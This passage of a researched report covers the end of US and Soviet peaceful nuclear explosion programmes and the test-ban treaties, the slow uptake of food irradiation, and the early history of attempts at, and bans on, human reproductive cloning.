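The three experiments had also cost about $82 million by 1974, and the U.S. Department of Energy reports an estimate that 25 years of gas sales would recover only 15 to 40 per cent of that. Experiments cost more than routine work, so this was not a fair measure of what a mature industry would have earned. *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* therefore treats the economics as uncertain, although it accepts that the technique worked. But a mature industry would have required explosions in hundreds of wells over several decades,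 and companies were unwilling to commit to that. The government had made such a commitment harder after Gasbuggy by raising the sponsors' share of an experiment's field costs from 50 to 90 per cent.

Meanwhile, companies were improving hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid and leaves no tritium in the gas. In the long run, this was the substitute that mattered. The oil embargo that began in October 1973 suddenly made fuel scarce and expensive, which gave nuclear gas an unusually good opportunity, but Plowshare had already set off its last explosion, Rio Blanco.

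In November 1974 Colorado's voters amended the state constitution to forbid any nuclear explosion in the state unless voters first approve it at an election, and no such proposal has ever been put to them. The amendment came eighteen months after Rio Blanco, so it did not stop the experiments, but companies still had plans for more wells when the campaign began, and requiring a vote before every project would have deterred most investors. The U.S. Department of Energy dates Plowshare's end to June 1975, though other histories say 1977. The department lists 25 proposed projects, besides Chariot, that were never carried out.

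### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union began in January 1965 with Chagan, which blasted a crater 408 metres wide in a dry river bed in Kazakhstan. The crater filled with water, and the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, Efim Slavsky, reportedly took the first swim. Farmers still watered cattle there in the 1990s. Over the next 23 years the programme used nuclear explosives for about thirteen purposes, which Nordyke lists by explosion:

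| Purpose | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Seismic surveys of the deep crust | 39 |
| Underground storage cavities | 25 |
| Increasing oil and gas output | 21 |
| Making heavy elements | 13 |
| Reservoirs, a canal and dams | 10 |
| Putting out gas well fires | 5 |
| Other | 9 |

In the seismic surveys, distant instruments recorded how layers of rock bent and reflected the waves from each explosion. The clearest success was against gas well fires, where four of the five explosions closed wells that every other method available in the country had failed to close. The storage cavities had mixed results, because water leaked into almost half of those at the two main sites.

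Excavation failed in the Soviet Union as well. Planners wanted to dig a canal to carry water from the Pechora river south to the shrinking Caspian Sea, using several hundred nuclear explosives for the middle 65 kilometres. They expected this to cut the cost by a half or two thirds. The 1971 trial, Taiga, used three 15-kiloton devices in waterlogged ground and produced a trench 700 metres long, whose sides slumped until it was only 10 to 15 metres deep. Soviet officials kept the plan for years afterwards, but set off no cratering explosions after 1974.

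Secrecy protected the Soviet programme from much of the opposition Plowshare faced. People near the sites seldom knew what was happening, and the Soviet press did not report where the explosions took place. Still, by the early 1980s academics and officials objected to moving Arctic rivers south, and the government had largely dropped the canal by the middle of the decade. Refineries in Perm refused oil from a field where two explosions in 1969 had contaminated the wells, so radioactive fuel was hard to sell even without a free press or elections. The field experiments had increased oil output at an apparently reasonable cost, but the ministry never adopted the method on an industrial scale.

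Nordyke's favourable verdict on the programme needs some caution, because he spent his career at Livermore and is sympathetic to the technology. Most of his figures also come from the Russian nuclear ministry, which published only a small part of its data. He is frank, though, about the problem that James Schlesinger identified on joining the AEC in 1971. Peaceful explosions can matter to an economy only if engineers use them at many sites, and each site, including the more than one hundred in Russia, is a possible source of radioactivity that somebody must monitor indefinitely.

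### Telling a tool from a weapon

A nuclear explosive for digging a canal is built much like a bomb, so the AEC ran Plowshare under secrecy rules from the beginning. If a ban on weapons tests still allowed peaceful explosions, a country could test new weapon designs and call them engineering. Even if inspectors kept measuring instruments away from the device, its designers could learn whether an idea worked from the size of the blast or from microscopic specks of debris, without anyone else knowing what they had tested.

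Weapons scientists proposed several remedies in the late 1950s. Each country could put a stock of existing devices under international guard before a ban began and use only those, or it could let its rivals inspect the inside of every device. But existing devices produced too much fallout for excavation. Clean ones needed new designs and new tests, which a ban was supposed to prevent, and opening them to inspection would reveal their secrets.

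The purpose of an explosion could be unclear. American officials at first took Chagan for a weapons test that had leaked by accident. The Soviet Union said three explosions near the Caspian Sea in 1969 and 1970 were experiments in making reservoirs, but nobody used the craters for water. Russian newspapers later reported that the military had been looking for a site to test very large weapons. No official has confirmed this, though Nordyke thinks it fits the history of Soviet testing.

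India was the most important case. Its scientists had attended international meetings on peaceful explosions and expressed interest in using them to mine copper. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful experiment in breaking rock. Other governments protested that India was becoming a nuclear power. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device was a bomb, and in 1998 India tested weapons openly. After 1974, a government that defended peaceful explosions was also defending the excuse India had used for testing a bomb.

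### From the 1963 treaty to the 1996 treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground explosions only if they caused no radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. The first American draft had an exception for peaceful uses, but the Soviet negotiators rejected it. The treaty therefore left contained explosions legal but made large craters very difficult. The AEC interpreted the treaty as permitting a crater if too little debris crossed the border to prove its origin. The Soviet Union interpreted it similarly loosely, and foreign monitors detected debris from both the Chagan and Taiga explosions.

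Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, most countries would give up nuclear weapons, and some worried that they would also lose the benefits of peaceful explosions. Article V promised that the nuclear powers would share those benefits without discrimination, charging as little as possible for the devices and nothing for the research behind them. The promise was meant to win over India, Argentina and Brazil, but none of them signed at the time. Several countries studied projects, including an Australian harbour that planners dropped in 1969 because it made no economic sense. No nuclear power ever carried out an explosion for another country under Article V.

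In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1976 they signed a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. By then the two governments had switched positions. The Americans had wanted an exemption for peaceful uses in the 1950s but now wanted the tightest limits, while the Soviet negotiators wanted to protect their canal project. The treaty allowed up to 150 kilotons for a single device and 1,500 for a group fired together. For the larger groups, the other side could place instruments nearby to check the yield of each device. This was the first American arms control agreement to provide for on-site observers, but neither country has carried out a peaceful explosion large enough to bring them in.

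The Soviet Union came close to giving up peaceful nuclear explosions in November 1977, when its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to suspend them for as long as a complete test ban lasted. Negotiators never finished that treaty, and the explosions continued until 6 September 1988. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government suspended weapons tests and applied the suspension to peaceful explosions as well.

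When countries resumed negotiating a complete test ban in the 1990s, only China insisted on an exception for peaceful explosions. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, quotes China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, as saying that a populous country short of energy and minerals "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". Many delegates thought China's demand was a bargaining chip. Canada told the Conference on Disarmament, where the talks took place, that it did not accept the concept of "so-called peaceful nuclear explosions". India, which hoped for recognition as a nuclear power, proposed extending the exception to any country that had already carried out a peaceful explosion. Pakistan opposed any exception because India might benefit.

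In June 1996 China agreed to a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, and Canada helped it draft terms it could present as a concession rather than a defeat. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, any member can ask a review conference to consider allowing such explosions underground. Every state at the conference must agree, and then every state must agree again to amend the treaty. The amendment must also rule out any military benefit. These terms let China say it had kept the option open, and other states could be confident that nobody would ever use it.

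The treaty is still not in force. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it by September 2026. Neither the treaty nor its review clause can take effect until 44 named countries have all ratified. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. (The Council also lists Indonesia as a holdout, but it ratified in 2012.) President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered nuclear tests, but none had taken place by late September 2026. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August that any resumption of testing could start an arms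 race. That dispute is about weapons, and no government is now asking for peaceful explosions.

### What the treaties stopped

The treaties did very little to end nuclear gas production in the United States. Contained explosions remained legal throughout, and the experiments stopped because of tritium, cost and the prospect of opposition at every well. The American programme had already ended or was ending when the 1976 treaty regulated it.

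The 1963 treaty had more influence on excavation. Trials could continue in the Nevada desert, but the treaty made the projects that would have justified them nearly impossible, because a canal through Panama would have spread fallout across borders. The commission also doubted that the technology would be ready, and nobody had a good plan for moving everyone off 16,000 square kilometres of land. Without a treaty, planners would probably have carried out more trials and might have dug a harbour somewhere remote, but they would still have struggled to find a government willing to accept the canal.

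The Soviet programme is the best evidence that arms control could stop the practice. The government set off no peaceful explosions while it suspended weapons tests in 1985 and 1986, but resumed them afterwards, so some officials still wanted them. Another suspension in 1989 ended the programme, which ministries had been using for two decades. This fits the definition of restraint, although the peaceful explosions ended as a side effect of a decision about weapons. The programme may have had little time left anyway, since Russian newspapers began exposing the old sites in the late 1980s and the excavation projects had ended years earlier.

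The 1996 treaty mainly confirmed the end of the two large programmes, which had already stopped, and it matters more to anyone who wants to start again. In the 1990s Russian weapons scientists proposed to destroy radioactive waste by packing it around a nuclear device in an Arctic tunnel. A 100-kiloton explosion would seal up to 200 tons of waste in melted rock for about $20 million. Nordyke thought the idea might have technical merit but saw little will to overcome the political obstacles, including the treaty. A government considering the proposal would also have to persuade its rivals that it was not testing a bomb.

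## Food irradiation: permitted but little used in the West

Food irradiation uses radiation to kill germs and insects in food. Like Plowshare, it came out of the search for civilian uses of nuclear science, but no treaty ended it. Shops in the United States have been allowed to sell irradiated chicken since 1992, yet most Americans have never seen any. The process works, and a few industries use it daily, but on a far smaller scale than its promoters forecast.

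### How radiation preserves food

A conveyor carries the food through a shielded room, where gamma rays, electron beams or X-rays irradiate it. Gamma rays come from cobalt-60, a radioactive metal made in reactors. Electron beams come from an accelerator, which operators can switch off, but the beams reach only a few centimetres into food. X-rays, made by firing an accelerator's beam at a metal plate, can penetrate a whole pallet.

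The dose is the energy each kilogram of food absorbs. One kilogray (kGy) is 1,000 joules per kilogram. Even 10 kGy would warm water by only about 2.4°C, so irradiated meat is still raw. The radiation kills microbes by breaking their DNA, partly through direct hits and partly through reactive fragments of water molecules.

| Purpose | Typical dose |
|---|---|
| Stop potatoes and garlic sprouting | 0.05–0.15 kGy |
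| Stop insects in fruit from reproducing | 0.15–0.4 kGy |
| Kill most disease bacteria in meat | 1.5–7 kGy |
| Clean spices | Up to 10 kGy in the EU, 30 in the US |
| Make meat keep at room temperature | About 45 kGy |

Radiation can make food radioactive only by altering atomic nuclei, which takes much more energy than breaking DNA. The food never touches the cobalt-60 used to irradiate it, and cobalt-60 gamma rays carry only about 1.3 million electronvolts (MeV), while knocking a neutron out of a carbon or oxygen nucleus takes more than 15 MeV. Regulators also limit the energy of electron and X-ray machines. China's standard, *GB 18524-2016* (2016), allows 10 MeV for electrons and 5 MeV for X-rays, the same as the international standard. Any radioactivity produced within those limits is far smaller than what food contains naturally.

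Microbiologists describe a germ's resistance by its D10 value, the dose that kills nine in ten. If N₀ bacteria receive a dose D, the number that survive is

N = N₀ × 10^(−D/D10)

*Inactivation of Uropathogenic Escherichia coli in Ground Chicken Meat* reports that the D10, the dose that kills 90% of the bacteria, is about 0.28 kGy in chilled chicken. Other researchers found a similar D10 of 0.27 kGy for dangerous strains in chilled ground beef. If the D10 is 0.3 kGy, a dose of 1.5 kGy cuts 100,000 bacteria to about one.

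Freezing makes bacteria harder to kill because the reactive fragments cannot move through ice. One laboratory measured a D10 of 0.98 kGy in frozen ground beef, which means the same 1.5 kGy would leave about 3,000 of the 100,000 bacteria alive, though another laboratory measured only 0.33 kGy. The D10 also depends on the germ and the food. *Electron beam processing of freeze-dried and frozen raw pet food* gives 0.55 kGy for *Salmonella* in frozen pork patties and 1.18 kGy in freeze-dried beef liver. A processor has to set the dose for the most resistant germ in a particular food and still keep the food cold, because survivors can multiply.

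### From Atoms for Peace to the bacon decision

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed applying atomic energy to agriculture and medicine. The US Army began a large research programme on irradiated food the same year because it wanted meat that soldiers could carry without refrigeration. Enthusiasts described irradiation as the first entirely new way of preserving food since canning, implying that it would be widely adopted.

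A spice company in Stuttgart was the first to irradiate food commercially, in 1957. West Germany banned the process two years later, and the company had to dismantle its machine.

The American government moved more slowly. In 1958 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a food additive was safe before selling it, and the law counted a source of radiation as an additive. The classification was a legal convenience, since the radiation does not stay in the food. Under the law, anyone who wanted to irradiate a food had to petition the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with test results, usually for each food separately, whereas canners had never needed permission to can a new vegetable.

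The FDA approved irradiated canned bacon in 1963 and irradiated potatoes the next year. In 1968 it withdrew the approval for bacon after re-examining the Army's animal studies. Some animals fed irradiated food had done worse than the others, and the experiments had serious flaws. The FDA had not shown that the bacon was harmful, but the 1958 law did not require it to. The Army then hired a contractor, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, to repeat the feeding studies, but the company did the work so badly that the results were unusable.

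### Approval after approval

In 1980, an expert committee of the UN's food, health and atomic agencies concluded that food irradiated up to an average dose of 10 kGy presented no toxicological hazard and needed no further toxicological testing. Paul Wynne of the International Irradiation Association, a trade body, sees this as the industry's great opportunity. The three agencies set up a group in 1984 to promote the process, and 48 countries had joined by the late 1990s. According to Wynne (2025), in *CICNTA Presentation*, the group produced few results and no longer exists.

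American approvals followed steadily:

| Food | FDA approval |
|---|---|
| Spices and dried seasonings | 1983 |
| Pork, against the parasite *Trichinella* | 1985 |
| Fresh fruit and vegetables | 1986 |
| Poultry | 1990 |
| Red meat | 1997 |
| Lettuce and spinach | 2008 |

The Department of Agriculture also had to approve irradiated poultry and red meat, which delayed poultry sales until 1992 and beef sales until 2000. Since 1986 the FDA has required shops to label irradiated food with the words "treated with radiation" or "treated by irradiation" and a flower-like symbol called the Radura. The rule does not cover ingredients, such as irradiated pepper in a sausage, or restaurant meals.

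Beef was the industry's best chance. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers contaminated with a strain of *E. coli* killed four children in the western United States. SureBeam, a company in San Diego, built electron-beam plants, and in 2000 supermarkets in Minnesota began selling ground beef it had irradiated for its customers. Several grocery chains and restaurants followed, but most large meat packers stayed away, and the company lost money. In 2003 it fell out with its auditors over how it had recorded its sales, and in January 2004 it went bankrupt. The dispute explains why the company failed when it did, but orders were probably weak too, since no other company took over its plants and customers and expanded the business on any scale.

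Ablan, Low and colleagues (2023), most of them at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, write that irradiation is still not commonly used in the United States.

### Europe's short list

The European Union harmonised its rules in 1999. Its common list of foods that may be irradiated has one entry, for dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings, but countries that already allowed other foods could continue to do so. Irradiated food must be labelled and, according to Just Food, so must irradiated ingredients present in small amounts. In 2022 and 2023 national laboratories tested 7,205 samples, more than 60 per cent of them in Germany, and found 51 that broke the rules, mostly because they were wrongly labelled or were foods that may not be irradiated.

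| Years | Food irradiated in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 7,832 tonnes |
| 2020–2021 | 5,029 tonnes |
| 2022–2023 | About 4,200 tonnes |

These totals come from Food Safety News' *Use of food irradiation in Europe drops again* (2025). The latest equals less than five grams a year per EU resident. Most of it is frog legs, which Europeans do not commonly eat. They made up 76 per cent of the total in 2020–2021, and poultry another 12 per cent, according to the European Commission.

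The decline may be a poor measure of public opinion, because Europe has so few customers for the process. Belgium treated 4,173 tonnes in 2020–2021, according to the European Commission's *Food and food ingredients treated with ionising radiation for the years 2020-2021* (2023), and 2,934 tonnes in 2022–2023, while Germany's total rose from 89 tonnes to 734. A few frog-leg importers changing their suppliers or methods could account for much of the trend.

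### Experiments on buyers

The best-known experiment on shoppers' attitudes is by Fox, Hayes and Shogren (2002), in *Consumer Preferences for Food Irradiation*. They recruited 87 people who did their household's food shopping in Ames, Iowa, and gave each an ordinary pork sandwich. Participants could bid to exchange it for one irradiated to kill *Trichinella*. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, so nobody had a reason to bid more or less than the exchange was worth to them. Any of the ten rounds could be the one that counted, and everybody had to eat a sandwich before leaving.

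All participants first read a neutral description. After the fifth round, some read a favourable text from the American Council on Science and Health, which stressed that irradiation destroys bacteria and has official approval. Others read an unfavourable text from Food and Water, Inc., a campaign group, which emphasised a possible cancer risk and lost nutrients. The largest group read both. Rousu and Shogren (2006), in *Valuing Conflicting Public Information About a New Technology*, later counted how many would have bought the irradiated sandwich if it cost 30 cents more than the ordinary one.

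| Text | People | Buyers before | Buyers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 18 | 7 | 10 |
| Unfavourable | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 50 | 19 | 9 |

People who read both texts kept lowering their bids, and by the end 63 per cent bid nothing, according to Iowa State University's *Negative Information Outweighs Positive in Food Safety Controversies* (2001). The researchers had told them that the unfavourable text came from a campaign group, but this made little difference. Fox and his colleagues worried that such reactions reward people who make inaccurate claims about new technologies.

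Rousu and Shogren still estimated that the favourable text reduced the effect of the unfavourable text by 68 per cent per person, although their groups were too small to rule out that it had no effect. The design also favoured the critics, since trichinosis was already very rare in the United States and participants were weighing a tiny benefit against a mention of cancer.

Bids in Ames could not go below zero, so they did not distinguish people who would have paid to avoid the irradiated sandwich from people who did not care. A Korean study, *소비자들은 방사선조사 육류를 선호하는가* ("Do Consumers Prefer Irradiated Meat?"), allowed negative values and found that people valued irradiated meat below untreated meat and that unfavourable information had the larger effect. By contrast, Nayga, Aiew and Woodward (2004) used real ground beef and real cash in the United States and found that people would pay about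 75 to 79 cents a pound for irradiation.

*Mexican consumers' attitudes toward irradiated and imported apples* (Murray, Gallardo and Prakash, 2024) reports a larger and more recent experiment, an online survey of 2,107 Mexican shoppers in 2021. Each person made nine choices between apples that differed in price, country of origin, risk of insects and treatment. A third of the shoppers read only a definition of irradiation, another third read a summary of scientific opinion, and the rest read a blog post by a fictional mother who had looked into it.

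People who read only the definition wanted a discount of 75 pesos a kilo for irradiated apples over untreated ones. Among people who read either of the longer texts, the discount was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Every group wanted a discount of 169 to 190 pesos for apples treated with chemicals. The order of preference is more believable than the amounts, because these discounts exceed the price of the apples in the survey, which was only 39 to 55 pesos a kilo. Participants spent no real money, were richer and better educated than Mexicans as a whole, and read no arguments against irradiation.

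Together these experiments suggest that most shoppers have no fixed opinion. They accept irradiation after a reassuring explanation and reject it after an alarming one, and if they read both, they usually reject it. Surveys are therefore hard to interpret. Food Safety News' *Review reveals growing support for food irradiation* (2025) describes a review of 27 studies in 15 countries, in which acceptance rose from 33 per cent in 1992 to 67 per cent in 2024. However, different countries contributed data at different times, and *The attitude of Polish consumers toward food irradiation* found that only 6 per cent of its respondents viewed irradiated food positively. Only about half of the people surveyed were familiar with the process throughout the review period, so many who said they accepted it had probably never had to decide whether to buy irradiated food.

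### The critics' case

Some objections are about safety. Radiation breaks molecules in food as well as in bacteria, and critics fear that the new chemicals could cause cancer. Most of these chemicals also form during cooking. The main exceptions are 2-alkylcyclobutanones, which form when fat is irradiated. In 2002 French and German researchers found that rats given these compounds along with a known carcinogen developed more and larger colon tumours. The doses were far higher than people would get from irradiated meat, and the European Food Safety Authority reviewed the evidence in 2011 and found no cause for concern. That conclusion is reasonable, though like most food safety assessments it relies on extrapolating from high doses.

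Irradiation also destroys some vitamins, particularly thiamine, in roughly the same way as heat. The loss is small at the doses used on meat but may not be small at much higher doses. In 2008 and 2009 dozens of Australian cats developed paralysis after eating imported pet food that had received a very high dose, and Australia banned irradiated cat food. The cause is still uncertain. Nobody has found a similar illness in people, who eat a more varied diet and much less heavily irradiated food.

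The argument about industry practice is stronger. Campaign groups such as Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch feared that meat packers would have less reason to keep meat clean if they could irradiate it afterwards. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when some British importers sent prawns that had failed bacterial tests to the Netherlands for irradiation and then sold them. Irradiation would not have removed any toxins the bacteria had already made.

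Supporters reply that the same complaint would apply to pasteurised milk, and that even a good slaughterhouse produces some contaminated meat. They cite Robert Tauxe of the CDC, who estimated that irradiating half of America's poultry, ground beef, pork and processed meat would prevent nearly 900,000 infections and 350 deaths a year (American Nuclear Society's *Food Irradiation*). Tauxe made the estimate in 2001, before the CDC sharply reduced its overall figures for food poisoning, so a new estimate would probably be lower. Food and Water argued, correctly, that proper cooking kills the same germs, but the 1993 outbreak happened because restaurants undercooked hamburgers, and irradiation protects people when meat is undercooked.

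A third objection concerned the radioactive sources. In 1988 caesium-137 leaked at a plant in Decatur, Georgia, that sterilised medical supplies, and the cleanup cost tens of millions of dollars. The American government had been promoting caesium from its nuclear weapons programme as a source for irradiators, which helped campaigners link irradiated food to nuclear weapons. SureBeam used electron beams, which need no radioactive source, but it still did not succeed.

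### Where irradiation spread

Asia irradiates far more food than Europe. The IAEA's *Social and Economic Impact Assessment of Food Safety Projects under the RCA* (2025) estimates that the Asian and Pacific countries in one of its cooperation agreements treated about 1 million tonnes for their own consumers in 2023 and 273,000 tonnes for export. That is some 600 times the EU's annual total, for about nine times as many people. The estimate is rough, because companies keep their volumes secret, and part of the apparent growth since 2000 comes from more countries reporting data. Even in these countries, irradiated food is less than 0.05 per cent of the food eaten, and irradiation is a treatment for particular products.

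China is the largest user of food irradiation, according to *Research on irradiated food status and consumer acceptance* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). At the end of 2024 it had 105 gamma plants and about 212 high-energy electron accelerators that mainly sterilised medical devices and treated food. The International Irradiation Association's *The Development of the Radiation Processing Industry in China* (2026) does not give the amount of food they handled, but it reports that strengthening the insulation on electric cables accounts for 63 per cent of the whole radiation business and medical sterilisation for another 12 per cent. A Chinese food company can buy time on a nearby machine built to sterilise medical devices instead of financing its own plant.

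The other growing market is fruit. Many countries refuse imports that might carry insects, but a radiation dose too low to harm most fruit stops the insects from breeding. Since 2007, India has been able to sell mangoes to the United States if it irradiates them first. In most of the eight export examples the IAEA studied, sales rose after irradiation began, though trade policy and economic growth may have contributed.

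Wynne thinks this use is becoming reasonably well accepted, whereas irradiation for food safety remains difficult. He had expected faster growth once governments agreed to phase out methyl bromide, a fumigant that damages the ozone layer. One reason for the delay, according to Murray and colleagues, is that the phase-out exempts quarantine treatments, so exporters may still use methyl bromide instead of irradiation to kill insects in fruit.

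### Law, labels, cost and substitutes

The law stopped food irradiation in West Germany in 1959, and it still keeps most irradiated food out of most EU countries. The EU deliberately keeps its list of permitted foods short, since exporters elsewhere would like to sell irradiated food to Europe. But China also limits irradiation to a list of permitted foods, and the United States has approved it for most meat, fruit and vegetables without much of a market developing. A European Commission review of the EU rules concluded that changing them would have a negligible impact while industry and consumers were reluctant (Open Legal Blog Archive's *EU evaluates food irradiation rules as usage declines* (2021)).

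The effect of labels is easiest to see in spices, which are legal to irradiate in both the US and the EU. An American manufacturer can put irradiated pepper in a sausage without mentioning it on the label, but a European one must declare it. By one international count, the US irradiated about 80,000 tonnes of spices in 2005, while the EU irradiated less than 600 tonnes of herbs and spices in 2020 and 2021 together. These figures are about 15 years apart, and European spice companies rely heavily on steam. But the EU bans ethylene oxide, a gas many American companies use on spices, which should have led European companies to irradiate more. In 2020 inspectors found ethylene oxide in sesame seeds from India, and the Commission review noted that irradiation could have served the same purpose (Whitworth (2021), in *EU evaluates food irradiation rules as usage declines*). Labels are the most likely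 explanation for much of the gap.

Labels explain less about why irradiation is little used for beef, since American restaurants can serve irradiated hamburgers without telling customers, and few do. Irradiated mangoes sell in American shops despite the label because shoppers cannot buy the same mangoes unirradiated. China also requires labels, although the comparison is weaker if manufacturers often omit them.

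For meat, cost and substitutes probably mattered more. A slaughterhouse can install steam cabinets or acid sprays on its own line, but irradiation usually means sending the meat to another plant and paying by the pound. In a survey reported in Newswise's *Consumers Say Safe Meat Worth the Higher Cost*, shoppers were also more likely to choose untreated meat when the alternative was irradiated than when it was steam-pasteurised. Those who chose treated meat would pay more for irradiation, which suggests a small group of keen buyers. The USDA Economic Research Service found that half of American consumers would buy irradiated meat or poultry, but only a quarter would pay extra.

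Irradiating mangoes pays for itself because it opens a whole market to the exporter. A packer who irradiates hamburgers prevents illnesses among people who will never know they were at risk, but earns more only if shoppers pay more. A supermarket that stocks the hamburgers gains even less and risks becoming the target of a campaign. It can decline to stock them without giving a reason.

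## Human reproductive cloning: refused on moral and safety grounds

Human reproductive cloning is meant to produce a child with the same nuclear genes as one other person, living or dead. Dozens of governments outlawed it before anyone had shown that it would work in people. Several people have announced or promised a cloned child, but none has provided evidence.

### How nuclear transfer works

Almost every cell in the body contains a full set of genes, but a skin cell uses only those it needs. An unfertilised egg can reset another cell's genes so that they direct the growth of an embryo again. Cloning by somatic (body) cell nuclear transfer relies on this. Scientists remove the egg's chromosomes, then fuse the egg with a body cell using an electric pulse, which also prompts the egg to divide. The embryo gets its nuclear genes from the person or animal that supplied the body cell. It gets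 37 more from the egg's mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, so most clones are not quite exact copies.

Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997) described in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* how they made Dolly the sheep this way at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh. They took cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and starved them for five days to stop them dividing, which seemed to make the genes easier to reset. Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell.

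Reproductive cloning and research cloning are identical until the embryo is five or six days old, when it is a hollow ball of about a hundred cells. To produce a child, a doctor would then transfer it to a woman's uterus. In research cloning, scientists instead extract the inner cells, destroying the embryo, and grow them in a dish as embryonic stem cells. These cells can become any tissue and would match the donor.

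People who think an embryo already has the moral status of a person see research cloning as no better than reproductive cloning, and perhaps worse. Progress Educational Trust's *The Case Against Human Cloning* states this view bluntly, describing the making of any cloned embryo as a reproductive act. Others object only to bringing a clone to birth. People also disagree about what the word "cloning" covers. The New Atlantis, a journal critical of cloning, notes in *Part Three* that some proposed American laws applied the word only to putting the embryo into a uterus.

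### What the animal losses imply for a human attempt

Wilmut and his colleagues fused 277 eggs with udder cells. Fusion succeeded in only 64 per cent of attempts, so they must have used more than 430 eggs. Twenty-nine of the 277 grew well enough to transfer, and one became a lamb. Ultrasound scans found 21 fetuses across all three kinds of donor cell they tried, and 62 per cent of these died before birth, compared with about 6 per cent after natural mating. One of the eight lambs born alive died within minutes.

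Monkeys are a better guide to people, and nobody cloned one from a body cell until Chinese scientists reported two in *Cloning of Macaque Monkeys by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2018). Both came from fetal cells. The team also tried adult cells, which would be needed to copy an adult, but the two infants born from those died soon after birth. Liao, Zhang and colleagues then tried cloning rhesus monkeys, a related species, in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear* (2024).

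| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Females | Pregnant | Born alive | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, adult cells | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Macaques 2018, fetal cells | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Macaques 2018, adult cells | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Rhesus 2024, standard method | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhesus 2024, replaced placenta cells | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The three monkey experiments that used the standard method produced 50 pregnancies and two surviving infants. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, did better, with five clones from 65 surrogates. Together that is seven successes in 224 surrogates, or about 3 per cent. If a woman had the same chance p, the chance that a clinic treating n women would get at least one surviving child would be

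1 − (1 − p)^n

At a 3 per cent success rate, the clinic would need about 22 women for an even chance of at least one success and about 95 for a 95 per cent chance. With 95 women, it could expect about 30 pregnancies, nearly all of which would fail, and one or two newborn deaths.

This estimate could be too pessimistic, since fertility clinics handle human embryos every day and know far more about them than anyone knows about macaque embryos. Most of the cloned monkeys also died around the fortieth day of pregnancy, when a loss is much less dangerous to the mother than a stillbirth. But the estimate covers only survival, and no one knows how healthy a cloned child would be at age ten or forty.

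Liao and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the placenta. Some chemical marks on the body cell's DNA survived the resetting, and some that an embryo needs were missing, so the placentas grew abnormally. The team therefore replaced the inner cells of a normally fertilised embryo with those of a cloned one. The fertilised embryo's outer shell formed most of the placenta, and a healthy male was born and lived for more than two years. With one success in seven surrogates, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to above 50 per cent. In people, the method would also use up a fertilised embryo for every clone.

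### The people who promised a cloned child

Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, made the most thoughtful case that human cloning was inevitable. In his 1997 book *Remaking Eden*, he argued that people who wanted children would want the new reproductive technologies, and that the market would supply these technologies even if governments banned them.

Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist with no clinic, announced around the beginning of 1998 that he would clone a child for infertile couples. He said he would go abroad if Congress stopped him. President Bill Clinton condemned the plan within days. Seed never raised the money he needed, and there is no sign that he ever made an embryo.

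In January 2001, Panayiotis Zavos, a specialist in male infertility at the University of Kentucky, and the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori announced a project to clone children for infertile couples. Zavos said the genie was out of the bottle and that responsible doctors should be the ones to use it. Antinori claimed in 2002 that a patient was pregnant, but presented no patient and no baby. Zavos said in 2004 that he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman, who did not become pregnant. In 2009 he told the *Independent* that he had transferred eleven such embryos to four women, again without a lasting pregnancy, and insisted that "the cloned child is coming".

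Zavos's account of transferring eleven cloned embryos without a birth is plausible, because at Dolly's rate of one birth in 29 transferred embryos, all eleven would probably have failed. But he published no independent proof that the embryos were clones.

The most famous claim to have cloned a human came from Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of the Raëlians, who believe that extraterrestrials created humanity in laboratories. On 27 December 2002 its director, the chemist Brigitte Boisselier, announced that a cloned girl called Eve had been born the day before. Boisselier said that five of the company's first ten embryo transfers had led to continuing pregnancies, a better rate than ordinary fertility clinics had and far better than anyone had achieved when cloning animals. She promised DNA tests, and the former television science editor Michael Guillen agreed to arrange them. In January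 he suspended the effort because Clonaid had not let his experts see the family, and said the claim might be a hoax. Clonaid later announced more babies but never allowed a test.

### The bans

Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for advice as soon as the news about Dolly broke. In June 1997 the commission reported that trying to create a child by cloning would be morally unacceptable "at this time". Safety was the only ground on which all its members agreed. It recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to review the evidence again.

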